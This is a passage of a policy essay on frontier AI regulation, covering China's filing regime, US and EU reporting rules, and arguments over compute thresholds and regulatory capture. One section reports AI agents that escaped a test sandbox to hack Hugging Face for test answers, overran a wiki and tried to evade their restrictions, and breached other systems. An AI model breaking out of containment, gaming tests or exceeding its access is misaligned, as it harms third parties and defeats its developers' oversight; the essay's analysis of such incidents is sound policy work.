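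In practice, officials test the service first. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what a company should check beforehand. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it draws 1,000 at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5% of those on a list it ought to answer. The provincial office runs its own tests and passes the application to the national regulator. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first approvals were granted.

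The regulator counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and just over 600 by November 2025. About 300 more products, built on models that had already passed, had gone through a lighter registration. These lists are far longer than any American or European register of frontier developers would be, because even a modest customer-service chatbot has to file.

China's system shows that a filing requirement can become a licensing requirement, whatever the rules call it, because a company cannot launch until officials are satisfied. But the tests focus on political speech and other prohibited content, and much less on whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the system is poor evidence that licensing reduces frontier risk. It is also poor evidence that a narrow American register would develop in the same way, since Chinese officials controlled what media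 companies could publish long before they regulated AI.

### What the American rules have produced

The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel the reports that Executive Order 14110 required. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them.

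The government has published none of the reports, and no public record shows how many companies filed, what they disclosed or whether officials acted on it. Grok 3, probably the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out a month after President Trump revoked the order. The reports therefore probably dealt mostly with plans, models still in training and large computing clusters, which could still have been useful to officials.

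California's SB 53 has made more information public, because it requires large developers to post their safety frameworks online. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, and other leading developers posted theirs around the time the law took effect in January 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked OpenAI's conduct against its framework and accused the company of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread an ambiguous passage.

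Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the law, and no penalty appears on the public record. The dispute still shows an advantage of publication over a confidential registry, because the Midas Project could compare a company's promise with its product without asking an official for anything.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. The office's first summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in 2027, so no public record yet shows how many reports it has received, if any.

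### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's duties for the most advanced models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

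The unit that uses these powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web. It can also draw on tips and on the 60-member scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Commission simultaneously opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The channel for these companies may prove the most useful, because they depend on the developer's documentation and soon notice when it is missing.

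Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, so the legal news site Mondaq must be wrong to date the first requests to 29 August.

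One set of requests went to some of the most advanced developers, which the Commission did not name, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other set, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Publishing those summaries is one of the basic duties, which do not require developers to notify the Commission. The AI Office lacked information from inside the companies, but it had evidently found more than 30 of them without using a register, which suggests that the few developers of very large models would not be hard to find either.

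The letters' legal force is less certain. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding and says that a developer of a general-purpose model could be fined for ignoring one. But Mätzler reports that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision. The distinction won't matter if the companies answer in full, but if one refuses, the AI Office may have to request the information by formal decision before it can impose a penalty.

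### Who told Brussels about Hugging Face

The first serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, a few weeks before the AI Office could enforce them. On 9 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) used a previously unknown flaw to get from the test environment to the open internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for the answers to the test.

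Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had already gone to the police. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A register of frontier developers with their contact details might have helped in those five days, because an official could have asked every developer on it within an afternoon whether the agent was theirs. If developers had complied with the EU's notification rules, the EU already had the information to compile such a register, but there is no sign that anyone contacted the developers to ask.

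*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials had given a different account on 31 July. One said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission of their incidents privately before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

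Benifei was probably wrong on the narrow point, since the officials were in a better position to know. But the officials have not said when OpenAI told them. A message on 20 July would have come before the blog post, but four days after the victim's announcement and eleven days after the attack began. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the dates that would show whether OpenAI met that deadline.

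The rest of the incident record is harder to follow. In early September, four researchers reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German website for software developers. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits there between 11 May and 2 July. They stored results and left hints for later agents, and some tried to get round their own restrictions. When journalists asked about this, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

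*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary from a training company, took this to mean a report about the wiki. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said that OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki episode or a third episode, in which independent researchers said its agents had tried to exploit a flaw at RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Regnier's words fit a report about the Hugging Face attack just as well, and Euractiv's account is more specific than Hennis's, so OpenAI probably reported only that attack.

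It may have been entitled to do so. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Hennis points out that a neglected wiki full of machine-generated messages is hard to fit into any of these categories. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Under the code of practice, signatories are also meant to use near misses when they reassess their own safety plans, but they have to report only serious incidents. The Commission may therefore never hear about the events that give the earliest warning.

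There is also a dispute over whether the Act applied at all. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this covers an escape during an internal test. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's position seems stronger for at least one of the models involved, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, as the trade association DIGITAL SME noted.

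Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had decided that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered was not enough, and had asked both for detailed information. Anthropic was involved because it had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called the Commission's inquiry an investigation. The requests cover the same topics as the August letters, so they may be the same requests and not a new step. At that point the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine.

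American law would have treated the same events differently. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the state, unless the agent had also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours for any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. If the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations, that rule would probably cover the Hugging Face attack and might cover the wiki incident.

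The bill would also let members of the public file incident reports with the Commerce Department, which would have given the researchers who found the wiki somewhere official to send their evidence. Large developers would normally have to send the department summaries of internal risks every three months. By 1 January 2028, the department would start sending Congress and the President a yearly report, without names, on the incidents it had reviewed.

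## The case that thresholds guard against frontier risk

Registers and incident reports are useful only if they cover the right developers. Defenders of compute thresholds argue that training compute is the best early sign of who those developers are. The fullest defences are the paper by Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Matteo Pistillo and Suzanne Van Arsdale of the Institute for Law & AI wrote with Heim and Christoph Winter. The two largely agree, as one would expect when Heim worked on both. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

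1. Severe new dangers will probably appear first in the most capable general-purpose models.
2. Models generally become more capable as developers use more training compute.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards.
4. No other measure available that early tracks capability as well.

They conclude that governments should use a compute threshold as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

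### From compute to danger

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, is about what it calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but that one may soon acquire, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Regulators can't list the models with such an ability in advance, so they have to decide where to look. According to the article, leading models had tended to arrive in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and took similar amounts of compute to train. The article proposed testing every model in the next wave and raising the threshold if none proved dangerous.

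Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more harm. They admit that better models also make fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to show which effect is larger.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that as developers add compute, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks. But compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk only imperfectly. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The risk from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared.

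Each imperfect link in this chain weakens the relationship between compute and risk. In the simplest statistical model, if each link had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Their paper dates from 2024, so newer evidence is needed to tell whether compute is even a crude proxy for the risk of the newest models.

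Heim and Koessler also argue that developers would find it hard to cheat a compute threshold, because with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A test score is easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability. Heim and Koessler count better training methods as ordinary progress, not cheating. That is fair to developers, but it doesn't help the public much, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes scrutiny even if its developer never meant to evade the rule.

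### Knowing early and checking later

Developers budget compute carefully for large training runs, so they know the total early. This matters most for security, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists and developers need protections in place during training. A rule triggered by test results would require those protections too late.

Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. Cloud companies bill customers for chip-hours, so they know roughly how much computing each customer used without seeing the model or its training data. Suppose an invoice shows 10 million hours on the chips Meta used for Llama 3.1. At top speed for the kind of arithmetic Meta used, those chips could have performed only about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. An inspector could tell from the invoice alone that the customer had not reached 10^26 operations on that company's machines.

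Governments have not yet made much use of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined, including the EU's and the former American one, relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical way to check them. A company that owns its data centres also has no cloud provider to confirm its figures. *Transformer* considers secret training very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is plausible for a well-known company whose employees might report the training, but it is less reassuring for a secret project backed by a foreign government.

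The alternatives to compute also have problems. Estimating each model's risk directly would be ideal, but the methods are too immature. Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but they are unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and a tester who finds no dangerous ability can't be sure there isn't one. Capability tests and user numbers also come too late to serve as a first filter. Some researchers favour "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have not agreed on how to calculate it.

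California's expert group advised against using compute alone but favoured it over tests based on the developer. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group said training compute may be the "most attractive option" and warned that a test such as the number of employees might miss important companies.

### What crossing the threshold means

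Heim and Koessler want the threshold to ensure that the government knows about a model and that its developer spends enough on testing to find out what it can do. They do not claim that every model above the threshold is dangerous, and they want decisions about restrictions to depend on the test results. Their general rule is that a cruder measure should trigger cheaper and less final duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does.

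They make an exception for a few precautions, chiefly security, that a developer should take before anyone knows the results. The developer should be able to drop these precautions if the model turns out to be harmless.

Using compute only to select models for testing is a good answer to the objection that some models above the threshold are harmless. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and careful testing shows that it gives no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks. The company has paid for the tests and some paperwork, but it can still sell the model. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether a law should rely on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer replies that a law can do both, by using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide which to restrict.

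That reply works only where the law has a second stage, as in the EU, where a developer can argue that its model is an exception. In California and New York, a developer has the same duties even if it proves its model harmless. Those states therefore use the 10^26 threshold to settle who is covered, which is a larger role than Heim and Koessler would give it. The unfairness to developers of harmless models is small because the duties are mostly to publish and report, but it would grow if legislators attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

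Using a threshold as a filter also does nothing to catch dangerous models below it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored computing clusters and any model that can be trained below the threshold remains safe. The safety case depends mainly on whether models below the threshold do remain safe, because missing a dangerous model would be much worse than testing a harmless one.

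Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" in comments to the California group, but recommended pairing them with tiers, exemptions and capability tests to reduce that danger. In the part of those comments on definitions, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed that legislators would need to update the thresholds as technology advanced.

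Regulators can also set the threshold below the level that worries them, to allow for later improvements to a model. Pistillo and his co-authors report that improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can add as much ability as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A regulator who started to worry at 10^26 operations might therefore set the threshold at 10^25. The lower threshold would cover more harmless models and more of the small companies that develop them.

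### Sparing small developers

Supporters also say that thresholds protect competition. If a law's duties apply only above 10^26 operations, everyone below that number is exempt without having to apply or hire a lawyer. That covers nearly all start-ups and academics, and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 operations for its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B.

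Requiring every developer to test for dangerous abilities would be much more burdensome than requiring tests only above a threshold. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year and a serious evaluation costs $200,000. Testing all of them would cost $200 million, while testing the ten trained with the most compute would cost $2 million. Transformer argues that a universal requirement would put many start-ups out of business and strengthen the largest companies. This comparison is somewhat unfair to critics of thresholds, most of whom don't propose testing every model. A law could instead regulate particular uses of AI, or select companies by their spending.

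The amount of compute a developer uses also indicates how much money it has. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chip rental for a training run would cost about $70 million at 10^26 operations and about $7 million at 10^25. Their assumptions were optimistic, and at the speeds Meta achieved, the cost would be nearly twice as high. Either way, a company that can pay for the larger run can probably pay for some safety staff. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs and that frontier runs would soon be beyond the reach of any start-up or academic group.

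He was too confident about start-ups. xAI was only about two years old when it passed 10^26 operations with Grok 3. It had billions of dollars from investors, so this doesn't show that an ordinary start-up could do the same, but the companies that cross the threshold will not always be incumbents.

A more basic weakness of the exemption argument is that a small company with no duties today may not be able to afford them when it grows. A start-up that has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and wants to use four times as much for the next one has to budget for the new duties. If they are expensive, the threshold could discourage the companies most likely to challenge the leaders, even though none of them yet pays anything.

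Falling prices make this worse. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost less than $9 million by about 2030. If compliance cost $2 million in both years, its share of the run's cost would rise from about 3% to more than 20%. Pistillo and his co-authors recognise that a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time and suggest adding a cost test. The American laws impose their heavier duties only on companies with large revenues or spending, which protects a growing company more than the compute threshold does.

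Supporters probably can't promise both that a threshold will keep tracking a fixed level of danger and that it will keep sparing small developers. As training methods improve, developers can build a model of a given ability with less compute, so regulators have to lower the threshold to keep catching that ability. But better methods and cheaper chips also put powerful models within reach of smaller companies, and exempting those companies would then require a higher threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss both pressures and don't claim to resolve them.

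Where the threshold is set therefore matters a great deal, as a dispute in autumn 2026 showed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the bill's threshold.

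Sacks has a point about the number itself, since a compute threshold of 10^25 now covers more than the leading developers. But the framework behind the bill also had a company-size test, which limited it to developers with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps that test, an ordinary start-up would remain exempt at 10^25 or even 10^27.

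### Disclosure, permission and prohibition

Supporters of compute thresholds want very different things to happen above them. The largest group wants disclosure, which is also the approach of the state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates.

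Others want the government to be able to block the training or release of a model. Belfield describes how a notification rule might develop into an approval requirement. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before training. Regulators could also decide whether to authorise a model's release, and companies that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

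Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between disclosure and licensing. In an essay on 30 November 2026, he called for independent safety tests and for government power to block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He opposes a complete pause. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a severe near-term risk.

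A third group would forbid the largest training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, four of which limit training compute. One is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call their plan a "Compute Pause Button". Another comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

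| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Licence from 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Licence from 10^25 |

The strictest cap is a thousand times lower than the loosest, and a hundred times lower than the level at which California requires a report. Setting a cap below a reporting threshold reverses Heim and Koessler's advice that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Their answer about harmless models does not help here either, because a developer barred from training a model can never show that it would have been safe.

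MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* offers a different defence. Its researchers concede that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and they don't consider the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake hard. They would rather limit abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which might be too late. They also allow for delay. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as one study they cite found, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24.

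The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let people keep using existing models but forbid large modifications to them. Its cap on training compute is just below the amount used for DeepSeek-V3. A run of that size costs only about a million dollars, so the agreement would bind start-ups and universities as well as the leading companies, and its threshold could not be defended on the grounds that it exempts smaller developers.

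A low cap would also be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and other methods can mostly detect facilities with 10,000 or more top-end chips, unless someone is actively hiding them, but that smaller facilities are much harder to detect. At the speed Meta achieved, 1,000 such chips would reach 10^24 operations in about a month but would need nearly 80 years to reach 10^27. A low cap therefore leaves more room for error in judging danger, but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

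Critics often take objections to licences or bans and apply them to thresholds in general. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks attacks a plan for testing and approving models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Delay is a serious objection to that plan, but a weak one to a law under which a developer publishes a report and releases its model the same day.

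Critics have better grounds for worrying that disclosure requirements will lead to approval requirements, since Belfield recommends that progression and Hadfield and her co-authors called registration a foundation for licensing. But the California and New York statutes don't let officials make that change themselves. Legislators would have to pass another law, which opponents could fight on its merits.

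## The case that thresholds and registration protect incumbents

Supporters of compute thresholds say that exempting small developers helps competition. Critics reply that the exemption ends just when a small developer becomes a serious rival, and that the leading companies know this when they ask for rules. This suspicion draws on economic theory that predates the first frontier model by about fifty years.

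### Why a company might welcome regulation

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who want a share, so limits on entry can serve established firms better. Import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

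Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He also admitted exceptions. Some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry. Small firms also often have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest got 3.8%. The revenue tests in the California and New York laws look like a similar concession to smaller firms.

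The theory is weaker at explaining how regulation begins. ProMarket (2021) notes that industries have opposed new rules too often to have plausibly secured them all. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which even rules that improve safety on balance can hurt competition. For example, drug-approval requirements favour large manufacturers, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Peltzman's version fits the AI laws better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

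Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how such a rule can be profitable. A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money while it waits. If it can raise its competitors' costs instead, they cut back at once and it can charge more, even if its own costs have risen too. A mandatory product standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant company almost nothing. In its simplest form, the strategy pays if

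Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the market price and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's own average cost at its existing output. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the company has paid for nothing.

Suppose a law costs every covered developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. If both previously had a 15% profit margin, the larger company's profit would fall from $1.5 billion to $1.48 billion, while the smaller company's $15 million profit would become a $5 million loss.

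If the smaller company closed and all its customers moved to the larger one, the larger one would recover its $20 million by keeping 20 cents of each new dollar in sales. But if four equal incumbents split those customers, each would spend $20 million to gain $25 million in sales, and would have to keep 80 cents of each new dollar to break even. Getting rid of one small rival is therefore a poor investment for a group of leaders, though it makes more sense if the law keeps out many rivals, or one that would have grown very large.

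Most compliance work is a fixed cost, which a company pays however much it sells. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each sale. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it gives a rival that stays in business no new reason to raise its prices, but it does affect whether companies enter or leave the market. If critics are right that AI thresholds protect incumbents, there should first be fewer developers near the threshold, and higher prices would come later.

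A rule can be good for the public and also profitable for some companies. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) makes this point and offers a partial test. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, the pursuit of profit does not explain it, though the rule may still be unwise. This test somewhat weakens the critics' case against the state laws. The $100 million company in the example would escape the heavier duties in California and New York, which begin above $500 million in revenue. At that level, $20 million is at most 4% of revenue. The company could be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years, but then $20 million would be about 6% of its average yearly AI spending.

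### The critics and their interests

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought the argument to a wide audience in 2023. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, July 2023) reported that he compared AI regulation to Prohibition. Sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it immoral, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it made their trade profitable. In Andreessen's view, large AI companies are the bootleggers, and they want "a government-protected cartel" with rules that require many lawyers and long compliance checklists. He later gave his own account of a private conversation in which, he said, Biden administration officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because two or three big companies would run the field (Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*).

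Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, told a Senate forum in late 2023 that some large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to avoid competing with open-source software. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* lists both licensing and "burdensome reporting requirements" as ways to "pull up the ladder". Ng was willing to place some burdens on big companies, and wanted more transparency from those with the most users. In a 2023 post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

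In October 2025, the charge came from the White House. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. A week later, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei had rejected the accusation and that the investor Reid Hoffman had defended the company.

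Those who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study based on interviews with AI policy experts, Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, and cited Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun among their examples. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that some challengers were also asking for government intervention. These interests don't make the critics wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make its warnings false. The critics describe several ways rules could entrench the leaders, some much more convincing than others.

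### Costs at the threshold

The most common complaint is that fixed costs fall hardest on the next company to cross the threshold. It must pay for lawyers, reports and security staff that the leaders already have, which leaves less for chips and researchers. Perault (2025) argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to such work and start-ups can't. The firm had complained in The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that requirements "kick in at the point when an open model becomes a competitive threat". In the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, a partner there, also raised the problem of falling computing prices.

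In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued that heavy spending doesn't show that a company is large, because investors give small AI developers large sums to cover the high cost of training. They proposed revenue thresholds instead, since a company with large sales can afford to comply.

Legislators in California and New York have since adopted revenue tests, so this complaint is much weaker there. But the firm had much higher figures in mind. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion in revenue, which would probably exempt even OpenAI and Anthropic. No law aimed at frontier developers could work at that level. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A requirement that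 cost $20 million to meet would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

The complaint that thresholds and registration protect incumbents would gain support if well-funded developers cancelled or shrank training runs and cited the legal duties as their reason. If newcomers kept crossing 10^26 operations at about the rate expected from falling computing prices, that would be evidence against it.

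When a duty takes full effect at a threshold, companies may also choose to stay just below that threshold. A host on a Lawfare podcast raised this problem about California's privacy law, and Perault agreed. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and would face $20 million in new costs above $500 million in revenue. At $499 million in revenue, it makes about $50 million in profit. Once it crosses the threshold, it won't make that much again until its revenue reaches about $699 million. Similarly, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations could tempt a developer to end a training run at 9.9 × 10^25.

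The incentive to stay below a threshold is a serious problem for slow-growing companies but probably a small one at the frontier. An AI company whose sales double every year would go from $499 million to $699 million in about six months, and its investors are paying for growth. A developer that stopped at 10^26 operations while the leaders went on to 10^27 would train with a tenth of their compute. Economists can test for the effect by looking for bunching, a cluster of companies or models just under the threshold with a gap just above it. If there is no cluster, the incentive is too weak to matter. But few developers publish their training compute, which this test requires.

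### Assessors, registers and standards

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors, and the conservative newsletter Amuse on X worries that very large developers would keep the few available on retainer, leaving nobody free to assess a company that later grew into that tier. It also worries that an assessor could reject a company without giving written reasons, leaving a court or a rival assessor nothing to check.

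The text of the bill does not support this argument about small companies. The newsletter contrasts a firm earning $5 billion with "a lab of 12 engineers", but the lab would not need a licensed assessor until it reached the bill's highest tier, with billions in revenue. By then it could bid for an assessor's time like anyone else. The worry would be more serious if Congress lowered the thresholds for that tier or if many state laws relied on the same few assessors. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require outside audits and that California will designate its own verification organizations.

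The newsletter suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers transfer valid results between assessors. Publishing waiting times would settle the argument about the queue, because the critics would be right if new clients waited months while established ones got prompt appointments.

Other critics expect a register to turn into a licence. They predict that the government will first create a list and an office to maintain it. After an accident, legislators will give the office power to refuse applicants, and the companies that already know its staff will get approved first. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Senate in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that calls for licensing would produce rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit". In 2026 the James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, opposed a plan to give the National Security Agency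 and another federal office early access to frontier models, arguing that government chokepoints expand if nobody checks them.

The leading companies' proposals make it reasonable to fear that thresholds and registration would protect incumbents. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body that would start with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market, while Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start. Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would.

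A government can prohibit a slide into mandatory licensing in advance. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and bars its use as authority for mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. A later president could revoke the order, so it offers only moderate protection.

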